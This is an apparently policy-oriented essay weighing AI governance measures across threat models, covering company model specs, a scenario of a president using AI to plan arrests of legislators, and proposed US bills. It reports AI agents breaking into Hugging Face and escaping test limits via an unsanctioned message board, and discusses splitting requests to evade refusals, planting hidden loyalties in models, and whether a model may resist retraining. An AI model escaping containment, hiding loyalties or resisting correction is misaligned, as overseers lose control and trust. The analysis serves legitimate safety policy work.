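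Taxing AI and labor equally would divide them less. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and the employer pays another $8,000 in payroll taxes, while AI can do the job for $54,000. The employer saves $4,000 by switching, even though the AI costs $4,000 more than the worker's wage. A 16% tax on AI, matching the payroll tax, would raise its price to about $62,600, and the worker would keep the job until AI became cheaper than people before tax. Somebody who wants useful adoption loses nothing here, because the switch saved the employer money only through lower taxes. But as AI replaces people, more of the government's revenue would come from AI, which is the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

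A legislature could also use the measurements to decide when stronger limits begin, for example by requiring human oversight in a sector only once AI made more than a set share of its major decisions. If adoption stayed as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the rule would hardly ever apply. Companies could hide how much they delegate to AI, so the figures would need auditing. The legislature should pass the rule early, because companies will lobby harder against it once they earn money from the decisions it covers.

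## Can safety measures themselves do harm?

Human oversight of critical decisions, which Kulveit and colleagues want governments to require, works only if the AI obeys its overseers and they don't abuse their control. Several measures that most people consider clear safety gains have a similar weakness because they give somebody more control. Alignment makes AI takeover less likely but makes AI more useful to a would-be dictator. Information security protects model weights from theft but can hide what a company's own leaders are doing. Monitoring users catches some attackers but could also be used to find dissidents. Under most beliefs about the threats, these measures are still worth having, but they do much more good if they also constrain the people in charge.

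### Whom does an obedient AI obey?

Much alignment work aims to make AI do what the person in charge of it wants. Some critics argue that this could help dictators, who can never be sure of the people they rely on. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, depended on informers who made mistakes or changed sides, and orders in any large bureaucracy get lost or delayed. A government staffed by reliably obedient AI would have far fewer of these problems. On this argument, every improvement in control makes AI more useful to whoever controls it, and the people who try hardest to gain that control may be the worst people to have it.

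The obvious reply is that AI nobody controls also concentrates power, because the AI itself holds it. Millions of copies of a misaligned model could work together as smoothly as a loyal AI workforce, and would need as little human help. Stopping alignment research would make it more likely that an AI took over rather than a president, and soldiers and officials would still lose their power to refuse orders.

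Critics can answer that reliable control tempts people who would otherwise hold back. A general who expects a robot army to turn on him has a good reason not to build one. Controllable AI is also easier to sell, which attracts investment and speeds up the field. But the general's fear protects the public only if he knows that his robots are misaligned. Forethought points out that someone might stage a coup with AI that only pretended to be loyal, and that the coup might succeed until the AI seized power for itself. AI companies also haven't waited for a solution to alignment before building stronger models, so fear of misalignment is probably a weak deterrent.

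Alignment research could do net harm in some cases, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose it cuts the risk of AI takeover from 30% to 5% but raises the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 10%, because a would-be dictator can now trust his AI systems. The combined risk falls from 32% to 15%, so the research does net harm only if the dictatorship would be more than about three times as bad as the takeover. Now suppose the research cuts takeover risk only from 4% to 1%, while dictatorship risk rises as before. The combined risk then rises from 6% to 11%.

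Even someone who believes the second set of numbers needn't oppose all alignment research. Experiments that show how models deceive their makers don't help anyone seize power, and might deter somebody who was planning to. Training a model to carry out any instruction from its owner would help an owner planning a coup a great deal, but alignment also includes training a model to refuse certain instructions, whoever gives them, which makes a coup harder. For someone who fears gradual disempowerment, reliability is itself a drawback, because employers will replace people sooner with AI that does what they ask.

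### What three companies ask of their models

Anthropic trains its models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how they should behave. A summary, *Claude's new constitution*, lists safety first, followed by good values and honesty. Safety here means "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI" during the current phase of development. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to let people correct it, but it doesn't want Claude to do everything they ask. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes a passage that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should likewise refuse to help with "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks.

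OpenAI relies more on a chain of command. Its *Model Spec* (2025) ranks the document's own fixed rules first, followed by OpenAI's other instructions, those of the developer who builds a product on the model, and those of the user. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it doesn't want models to pursue that goal on their own. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. This is a power-concentration argument for obedience, since a company that decides which requests deserve an answer also has power over what its customers can do.

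OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Under a new section, models should support people's attempts to oversee them, correct them or shut them down, and should flag any sign that oversight has been compromised.

Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September, a 37-page document meant to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

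All three companies want models that people can stop, as would someone who fears an AI takeover. They differ more on how a model should respond to an improper order from someone authorized to give it orders.

### A president's order

Suppose a country's legislature is about to vote on removing its lawful president. The president uses the proper channels to tell an AI system in the interior ministry to find out where each opposition legislator will spend the night and to plan their arrests. She says they are plotting with a foreign power.

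Under Anthropic's constitution, the official's position doesn't settle the matter, because even Anthropic gets no exemption. Arresting legislators to prevent a vote is a very clear case of illegitimate power, and Claude should refuse. But the alleged plot might be real, or the ministry might have forged convincing evidence of one. A soldier can see whether the protesters in front of him are peaceful, but a model may see only the documents the ministry supplies. Anthropic also wrote the constitution for its general-access models, so a version built for a government might follow different rules.

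If Claude refuses, the ministry may try to retrain it. One could argue that a president planning a coup isn't an "appropriate" overseer, so Claude may resist retraining. But people who fear AI takeover don't want a model to resist correction whenever it judges its overseers illegitimate, because a misaligned model could reach that judgement about anyone. The safest compromise between the two threat models is a model that refuses the order but accepts the retraining. Its refusal still delays the president and forces her to involve whoever does the retraining.

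Under OpenAI's text, the ministry is a customer, and the model should obey it unless a higher rule forbids it. The 2025 version has red lines against helping with persecution or mass surveillance, and OpenAI also promises not to allow uses that involve "eroding participation in civic processes". Mowshowitz reports that these red lines stayed the same in 2026. The president's order appears to cross at least one of them, so the model should refuse. If she asked only for help moving loyal police units to the capital, the order might be legal and cross no red line, in which case the chain of command would favour obeying.

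After refusing, the model would not warn the legislature. The 2025 text forbids the model to adopt the aim of "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", and gives whistleblowing as an example. Under the 2026 revision, the model should flag compromised oversight, but that helps only if someone other than the president's staff receives the warning. OpenAI has a good reason for the restriction. A model that reported people to the authorities on its own judgement would make mistakes and could itself be a means of repression.

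Microsoft's ranking doesn't produce a refusal by itself, because it puts human control first and a human is giving the order. The draft also bans certain actions (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). If one of those bans covers this order, a model that followed the code would fail at the task rather than look for a way round the ban.

Under any of these texts, the president could improve her chances by splitting the job into separate requests. She could ask for the legislators' addresses, saying that police need them to protect the legislators, and ask separately for a plan to close the roads around parliament. Mowshowitz notes a new rule that OpenAI's models should not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly, but here a human does the delegating. A model that sees only one harmless request can't refuse the plan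 it belongs to. Someone would have to examine the requests together, which means keeping records of what the president's staff ask.

### Promises that a company can rewrite

Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI still warns that the models it sells "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The companies can also change the documents. An essay on Lawfare objects to Anthropic's use of the word "constitution", because a constitution protects the ruled by limiting the ruler's power, and Anthropic's was not written to do that. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes Anthropic's constitution as an alignment tool that doesn't create legal liability.

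In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz says he thinks it is far too early to make the constitution hard to amend, since it addresses extremely difficult questions and is at best a second draft. He is right if the main danger is a mistake in the text, but easy amendment is a serious weakness if the main danger is the company's own leadership. Requiring public notice before changes to the rules on seizing power, while leaving the rest easy to amend, would address much of both concerns.

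Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a model should follow the version of the Spec it was trained on and ignore any later one. This makes it harder to change a model's loyalties quietly, because a chief executive can't just give it a new document and would have to retrain it or find a copy without the safeguards. OpenAI says such "rail free" models can be very useful for safety testing, though the models it releases publicly should follow the Spec. So the rules in these documents protect the public only if someone guards the training process and the unrestricted copies.

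### Security that binds the boss

Ordinary information security mainly guards against outsiders, and the secrecy that keeps them out also hides what insiders do. An executive can even cite security to justify excluding an inconvenient colleague. This kind of security is clearly good under the misuse threat model, but under the power concentration model it could help or harm, because it guards against foreign thieves while shielding domestic plotters, and both are dangerous.

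Forethought proposes security strong enough to withstand the company's own senior executives. If a chief executive can copy the model weights without anyone else's consent, so can a spy who blackmails him or a hacker who steals his password. Requiring consent from several people in different departments prevents any of them from copying the weights alone. The same rule obstructs a misaligned model. The AI agent that broke into Hugging Face spread using stolen credentials, which are less useful when no single credential gives access to everything.

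How well a two-person rule works depends heavily on who the second person is. Suppose that retraining the best model takes both the chief executive and a senior engineer, and that any given engineer has a 5% chance of agreeing to plant a loyalty in it. A chief executive who can ask only one engineer will probably fail. But if the chief executive can replace each engineer who refuses, the chance of finding a willing one within ten tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If an AI trained to obey executives does the engineer's job, it will almost certainly agree. The second person should therefore be a human whom the chief executive can't appoint or dismiss, perhaps an auditor chosen by a regulator.

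A two-person rule slows legitimate work, and a company in a race will want exceptions for urgent repairs. The rule could let one person shut a model down at once while still requiring two to copy or retrain it, since a wrongful shutdown is easier to reverse than a theft. The company can also keep its models secure while letting outsiders examine them on its premises, just as a bank can let auditors inspect its vault without giving them the gold.

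### Watching the users

A company that screens what people ask its models can stop some attacks before they happen. OpenAI's 2025 Spec explains that the company uses automated monitoring to look for breaches of its usage policies. After a human reviews a case, the company may refer it to the police if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety.

Attackers are so rare that even an accurate monitoring system flags mostly innocent people. If a service has 100 million users and 100 of them are planning an attack, a system that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people. Reviewers would read the private conversations of more than 1,000 innocent people for each attacker they find. Someone who expects a pandemic weapon may think this loss of privacy is minor, but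 someone who fears a coup will notice that a permanent staff reads private conversations and that anyone who controls the system can change what it looks for.

A monitoring system built to find bomb makers might need only a new description of its target to find strike organisers instead. People already tell chatbots about their politics, health and money without being asked, whereas the Stasi had to recruit informers. A union that plans its strike with an AI adviser may also reveal the plan to the adviser's owner, so monitoring weakens the bargaining power that people still have under gradual disempowerment. OpenAI's red line against mass surveillance limits what its models will help with, but it can't stop a government from demanding the company's records.

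A company could get much of the benefit of monitoring conversations by searching them for a short list of mass-casualty threats, deleting all other conversations soon afterwards, and requiring a court order for any other search. But it would miss some attackers who reveal themselves only over many weeks.

Someone who fears AI takeover mainly needs records of what the AI does, such as which files an agent opened or which machines it contacted. A company can check most of these records without knowing who the user is. Monitoring AI agents closely and their users lightly therefore keeps most of the protection against takeover while adding less capacity to surveil people.

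### Rules against AI-assisted coups

Forethought wants developers to train AI to follow the law, and to write that duty into government contracts and documents like the Model Spec. It also wants AI that does research to refuse to plant secret loyalties or help anyone bypass security.

A duty to follow the law gives little protection against a coup if the law has gaps or the person planning the coup can influence what it permits. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with AI that carries out any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers persuade the company that these would hurt productivity. The AI will then insert a hidden loyalty into the next model if told to, unless a law forbids it. In another scenario, a popular president replaces officials with AI that prioritizes presidential directives and makes only minimal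 legal checks, and the courts allow it under pressure.

Specific prohibitions are easier to write and test than general ones. A tester can ask a model to disable an audit log or hide an instruction in training data, and see whether it refuses. A general rule such as "Do not help with an illegitimate seizure of power" covers more cases, but testers will disagree about the right answer in many of them. A developer probably needs specific rules for the acts that any technical coup would require and a general rule for plans nobody foresaw.

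Tests also have to resemble real use. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI tells its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly tells them not to. This should make the models' behaviour in tests a better guide to their behaviour in real use. But the exception is risky, because a president could tell a model that the arrest of the legislature is an exercise.

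Audits for hidden loyalties are harder to evaluate. Forethought proposes that auditors examine the model, its training data and the code that ran the training. To test the auditors, one team could plant loyalties in test models and see whether another team finds them. Finding nine out of ten would show how well the auditors detect loyalties like the planted ones, but not how well they would detect one that a more capable AI designed to escape that audit. A clean result is therefore useful evidence against a clumsy plot but only weak evidence against a sophisticated one.

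Dividing authority matters in armies as well as in companies. Forethought proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Nobody can say exactly how much that is, because it depends on whether the remaining forces would resist. A limit of a third of an army's robots would be too high if the other two thirds did not intervene.

Forethought also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. Suppose each supplier provides an equal share of the force and independently has a 2% chance of selling systems with a hidden loyalty.

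| Number of suppliers | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that more than half of the force is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.008% |

If a plotter needs most of the force, going from one supplier of military AI to three makes a coup about 17 times less likely. If a third of the force is enough, the same change makes a coup almost three times as likely, because the plotter has more suppliers to corrupt and needs only one of them. Buying from several suppliers is safer only if the uncompromised systems can and will stop the compromised ones, which an army would have to plan for and rehearse. The suppliers also need to be independent, which they are not if they all build on the same company's model.

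Using several suppliers also would not help against a president whom every system openly obeys. In Forethought's robot-army example, the designers never decided whether the law or the head of state came first. Five suppliers could all leave this undecided, so the government would have to specify which comes first in the contract, before a crisis gave the president a reason to demand priority over the law.

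## Which policies help under every threat model?

A policy is robust if it helps, or at least does no harm, under every threat model considered. For example, a contract that puts the law above the head of state makes military AI harder to use in a coup, and it does almost no harm if the real danger is an engineered virus or a runaway AI. Outside audits, whistleblower protection, incident reporting, government expertise and defences against cyber and biological attack are nearly robust, as long as no single office controls them. Transparency is robust as long as it doesn't help rivals build the same AI faster. Requiring government approval before release is not robust, because it protects against misuse by giving officials power over who may compete.

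### Two lists of agreed policies

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out what the two sides agreed on. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who had worked on *AI 2027*, wrote it with Narayanan, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. It grew out of a two-day workshop where people from both camps looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

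Its forecasts are now out of date. The paper predicted that AI would remain mostly a tool, unable to work alone for long, until it could do virtually everything that top humans can, which would probably not happen before 2029. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for this. The paper also predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. But by the end of 2026, AI agents had spent a weekend breaking into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had found a new way to attack encryption.

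The policy agreements don't depend on these dates, so they can still be right. Both sides want more alignment research and ways of controlling AI that would work even if alignment failed. They would not let current AI run critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decision-making. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers. They think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, though not as fast as possible. They want governments to hire people who understand the technology and to watch for companies rapidly improving their AI in secret. Both sides consider that dangerous, although they disagree about whether self-improvement would lead to superintelligence.

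Narayanan and Kapoor had already drawn up their own list in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. It is based on resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working, and it has four groups of policies:

1. **Society in general.** Protect the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
2. **Capacity to respond.** Fund research on risks, require transparency, build technical expertise in government, cooperate internationally and improve public understanding of AI.
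3. **Specific protections.** Set up early-warning systems and incident reporting, develop defences against known risks, encourage defenders to use AI, and protect researchers and whistleblowers.
4. **Spreading power over AI.** Promote competition and open models, make AI widely available for defence, and have several regulators instead of one.

They call all but the last group "no regret" policies. They admit that spreading power could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend it only cautiously.

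The two lists overlap a good deal, but that is weak confirmation because Narayanan and Kapoor helped write both. A policy that both camps accept should still be sound if one of them is wrong about fast takeoff. But neither camp started from the fear of a coup or gradual disempowerment, and some of their shared policies look worse to people who start from those fears.

### Agreements that other threat models upset

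Spreading AI through the economy is the clearest case of a policy that both camps endorse but that does harm under gradual disempowerment. The joint article expects it to bring immediate benefits, better defences and a better understanding of AI's strengths and weaknesses. Kulveit and colleagues could accept all of that and still object that every job AI takes over leaves institutions less dependent on people.

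Keeping AI out of critical systems does better. It denies a misaligned model the means to do great damage, limits what an attacker gains by hijacking a model, and keeps people in positions where they can refuse an order. But people with different threat models agree on this only for current AI. *AI 2027* adds in a footnote that it may make sense to hand over important decisions once someone has rigorously shown that the AI is aligned or under adequate control. Such a demonstration would reassure someone who fears an AI takeover but not someone who fears a coup, because aligned AI is also more useful to a would-be dictator, which is a drawback of alignment research too.

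Support for the press could also flip sign, depending on who funds it. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that governments consider funding journalism through taxes on AI companies. A newspaper that depended on that money would have a reason to soften its coverage of both the government and the AI companies. Under the power-concentration model, an independent trust with a fixed endowment would be safer than a yearly grant.

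One no-regret policy on their list depends partly on a riskier one. They want to encourage defenders to use AI whatever happens, but they admit that making AI widely available for defence could backfire. Encouragement achieves little unless enough defenders, such as software companies, can get the models through vetted access or public release.

### Seven policies under four threat models

The table compares seven policies with doing nothing. Most of the policies come from the two lists. The ratings are judgements about how each policy would work, since nobody has measured most of these effects.

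| Policy | Fast takeoff | Misuse | Power concentration | Gradual disempowerment | Main way it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Mostly helpful | Mostly helpful | Helpful | Mildly helpful | Rivals learn how to speed up their research, or attackers learn what a model can do |
| Outside audits | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful if auditors are independent | Little effect | A dangerous model passes and people stop worrying about it |
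| Whistleblower protection | Helpful | Little effect | Very helpful | Little effect | Someone leaks model weights or a dangerous method |
| Incident reporting | Helpful | Helpful | Mildly helpful | Little effect | Attackers read about a flaw before anyone repairs it |
| Government expertise | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful if several branches have it | Mildly helpful | The experts serve only the president, or the companies they oversee |
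| Cyber and biological defence | Mildly helpful | Very helpful | Mildly helpful | Little effect | The state turns tools for detecting attacks on its opponents |
| Wide oversight of powerful AI | Helpful | Mildly helpful | Very helpful | Mildly helpful | More people can leak secrets, or developers seek out the most lenient overseer |

Incident reporting would provide better evidence than the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the database relies on news reports, so it reflects what journalists choose to cover. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a British parliamentary committee asked the government what companies had to report about such incidents and whether the rules were adequate. The committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), says the models had escaped their test limits by communicating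 through an unsanctioned message board.

A company should report a flaw to the people who can repair it before it tells the public, to avoid helping attackers. An incident-reporting rule that covered only malfunctions would miss a coup, because the AI would be doing what its owner wants. The rule would do more against power concentration if it also covered deleted logs, unauthorised retraining and any use of models without safeguards. Gradual disempowerment may produce no incidents at all, so Kulveit and colleagues want statistics on AI's share of the economy and of major decisions.

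Whistleblower protection matters most when a company improves its AI in secret, because only its employees would know. Suppose 100 people know about a secret project, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 87%. If automation leaves only ten people who know, that chance falls to 18%. Legal protection that raised each person's chance to 6% would bring the overall chance up to 46%. Protection is therefore still worth having in a largely automated laboratory, but it can't make up for the smaller staff.

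The law should protect reports to named recipients, not every leak, since an employee who posted model weights online could arm attackers. At least one recipient should be outside the executive branch, in case the president is involved in the reported misconduct.

Auditors have already disagreed with a company about its risk assessments. In May, the evaluation group METR (2026) found that Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's criticisms included the sample size and framing of a survey Anthropic had relied on. The group was also more worried than Anthropic when it reviewed the next assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed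 the company's early-warning threshold.

Drawing safety auditors at random from an approved pool would make it harder for companies or the government to bias an audit. In early December, the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Companies that choose their own auditors may prefer ones who are less likely to disagree, and an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. If the government assigned the auditors instead, it could send a friendly one to a favoured company and a hostile one to its rival.

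Governments also need their own experts to understand what auditors find and to organise defences that people outside the AI companies must carry out. These experts can easily lose their independence. In its letter, the committee said the chair of ARIA, a British public research funder, had a clear conflict of interest because he was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while keeping his post. Expertise could also serve a power grab if only the army and the intelligence agencies had it, so legislatures and courts need experts too.

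Better cyber and biological defences protect against both human attackers and AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome it if fear of AI led governments to spend more on long-neglected dangers such as pandemics, but they warn against treating these as AI risks that need AI-specific remedies. Under the power-concentration model, whether a defence helps or harms depends on how closely it requires the state to watch people. Testing sewage for unusual viruses doesn't identify anyone, whereas a record of who met whom could help a government find its opponents.

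Wide oversight means legislators, courts, auditors and perhaps allied governments can see what a developer of powerful AI is doing. Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of several competing regulators is riskier, because a developer could choose whichever had the weakest rules. Many bodies can share the right to inspect a model without each having the right to approve it.

### When transparency helps a rival

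The joint article calls for companies to quickly tell the public about the latest trends in AI capabilities. A year later, an outside assessment of Anthropic showed that such disclosure can conflict with another aim of people who fear a fast takeoff, which is to avoid speeding up the race.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used extensive internal data to estimate how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could disclose the removals and whether important findings depended on the missing parts. METR writes that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers.

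Suppose Anthropic leads its nearest rival by three months, and the missing evidence would save that rival one month. Publishing it would not directly bring forward the first dangerous AI, because Anthropic would still be ahead. But Anthropic could spend only two months on safety, instead of three, without losing its lead. Someone who fears a fast takeoff would see that as a loss, provided Anthropic would have used the time for safety, while someone who fears that one company will dominate the rest would see the smaller lead as a gain.

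Redaction also has a drawback under fast takeoff. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't see it. A government that has to decide whether to slow AI down must rely on conclusions that outsiders can't check.

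Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report in November, and the company refused. In its reply on 4 December, Anthropic accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne (2026) answered the same day, in a letter with the same title, that even a good reason for not publishing the material did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for it by 11 December.

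Confidential disclosure is a reasonable compromise because it would let people outside the company examine the evidence without giving it to rivals. But members of parliament might struggle to interpret evidence that specialists disagree about, and they could not tell voters exactly what had alarmed them. If someone on the committee leaked the report, the effect would be the same as publishing it.

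The company's right to redact also creates a conflict of interest, since evidence that would embarrass Anthropic might also be useful to a competitor. This conflict seems to matter less on some subjects. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no redactions were important to its conclusions. Companies may therefore be able to publish most of what they know about how their models misbehave, while showing evidence about the speed of research only to a restricted group. A judge or an independent regulator could settle disputes about which evidence to restrict, so that the company didn't decide alone.

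### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. Representative Lori Trahan had revised an earlier bill, the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act was still a draft by two Democrats and a Republican, who had published an outline in November. Hashim and colleagues write that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

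| Provision | Bills that contain it | Likely sign |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of advanced models | All three | Robust if the evaluators are independent |
| Freedom for states to pass stronger laws | All three | Mostly robust, but may burden small developers |
| Power to block dangerous models | All three | Helps against takeover and misuse, but could help a power grab |
| Approval before release | MONITOR | Helps against misuse, but could help a power grab |
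| Government evaluators inside companies | SAFE AI | Robust if they also report outside the executive branch |
| Liability for a model's unintended actions | SAFE AI | Mostly robust, but narrow |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | SAFE AI | Helps against fast takeoff, but mostly a cost on the normal-technology view |

The treatment of state law has changed since the summer. The original FRONTIER Act would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). California, New York and Illinois already have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A single national standard would be cheaper to follow, but one federal decision could weaken it everywhere. A national minimum that states can exceed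 is safer from the perspective of someone who distrusts the federal government, and does no harm from the perspective of someone who fears AI takeover.

The approval rule in the MONITOR Act flips sign most clearly. Like vetted access, it could keep a dangerous model from attackers, but the developer could still use the model in its own research, and officials would gain power over who may compete. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to some restrictions on principle, arguing that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They contrast licences for AI models with funding for defences, which restricts nobody.

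An approval rule may look better if the realistic alternative is informal government control. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. In June, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without publishing its order or its reasons. A licensing law with written criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal could give officials less arbitrary power than they have now. Someone who fears a power grab could therefore support such a law, even if they would prefer no approval rule at all.

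The SAFE AI Act would do more before release, because government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, also called for "truly independent monitors" inside companies, but his bill and the FRONTIER Act rely on independent verification organisations to do the testing. Government evaluators don't depend on companies for business, but under the SAFE AI Act they would work for the same government that could block the companies' models. Sending their reports to Congress and the Commerce Department at the same time would make it harder for officials to misuse or hide the findings.

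The Act is also the first of these bills to deal directly with the speed of AI development. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing body, require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which in effect would let it ban fully automated research. A limit on growth is most useful to someone who fears a fast takeoff. It could also stop a leading company from pulling further ahead, if the same limit applied to everyone. Human oversight comes closer to helping under every threat model, because it keeps employees in the research who can object or report what they see.

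Making developers liable for their systems' unintended actions against third parties would give them a reason to prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor consider liability better suited to AI than trying to assess every risk in advance, though they note that it can be hard to show what caused a harm and that fear of lawsuits can discourage useful development. Liability does little about the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for a global catastrophe, a coup is an intended use, and replacing workers is legal. If courts also held the makers of open models responsible for what other people's modified versions did, liability could end open release, and it would then flip sign as a ban does.

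Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the law in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, which could be too late in a fast takeoff. But the Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would start almost immediately. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, describes this as a targeted power for a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). For more than a year, the government would have the power most open to abuse without most of the evaluations that should guide it. Congress could reduce this problem by starting incident reporting and outside evaluation first, and by having a court review any emergency order within days.

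### Are robust policies strong enough?

Policies that everyone can accept may be too weak for the worst cases. In a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argued that transparency will keep falling short without binding federal standards. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). The coalition wants the government to set those standards, and it wants independent audits to be mandatory because voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

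Someone who puts the risk of AI takeover at 30% has good reason to agree, because if audits and reports removed a tenth of that risk, 27% would remain. Even a mandatory audit does little if a company can fail it and carry on.

A weak law might also prevent a stronger one. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and could make stronger regulation less likely. If he is right about the politics, even a bill containing only helpful measures could do net harm under fast takeoff, because Congress might consider the problem solved.

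Supporters of robust policies can answer that stronger measures depend on these policies. A regulator can't enforce a limit on the speed of AI research if the company won't show it how fast the research is going. Narayanan and Kapoor make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself, and incident reports might persuade people who now see no need for tougher rules. People can also keep arguing over licensing after the robust measures pass, provided the law leaves room for stricter rules later. All three bills leave some room by letting states go further.

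This answer is least convincing in a fast takeoff, where the disaster might come only months after the evidence. Congress could save time by deciding in advance what happens when a model fails an audit. For example, if independent testers found that a model was hiding its goals, the company would have to stop using it for research that day, and a court would review the decision within a week. This rule is less robust than the audit, because a false alarm would delay the company's research and a hostile tester could abuse it. But it would restrict a company only after testers had found evidence of the danger, so people who think AI takeover is unlikely should expect it to do very little harm.

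## What does the evidence say about which threat model is right?

Whether Congress should go beyond audits and incident reports depends on how likely each danger is. By December 2026, the evidence had strengthened the case for fast takeoff the most, though there is much better evidence that AI speeds up AI research than that AI will turn on its makers. Attackers are using AI for many more cyberattacks, mostly against weaknesses that good security would have fixed. A few companies and officials control the strongest models, which makes a power grab easier but doesn't show that anyone is planning one. Gradual disempowerment has the least evidence, partly because its early stages would look like ordinary economic change.

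### Is AI research speeding up?

If the fast-takeoff model is right, progress should accelerate as AI takes over research. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best test of this so far, despite the company's redactions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

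The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It guesses, with what it calls substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

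The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says this lower figure may arise because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic's models are also getting close to the top score on many of the index's tasks. These tasks are all well specified, and progress on messier work could be slower.

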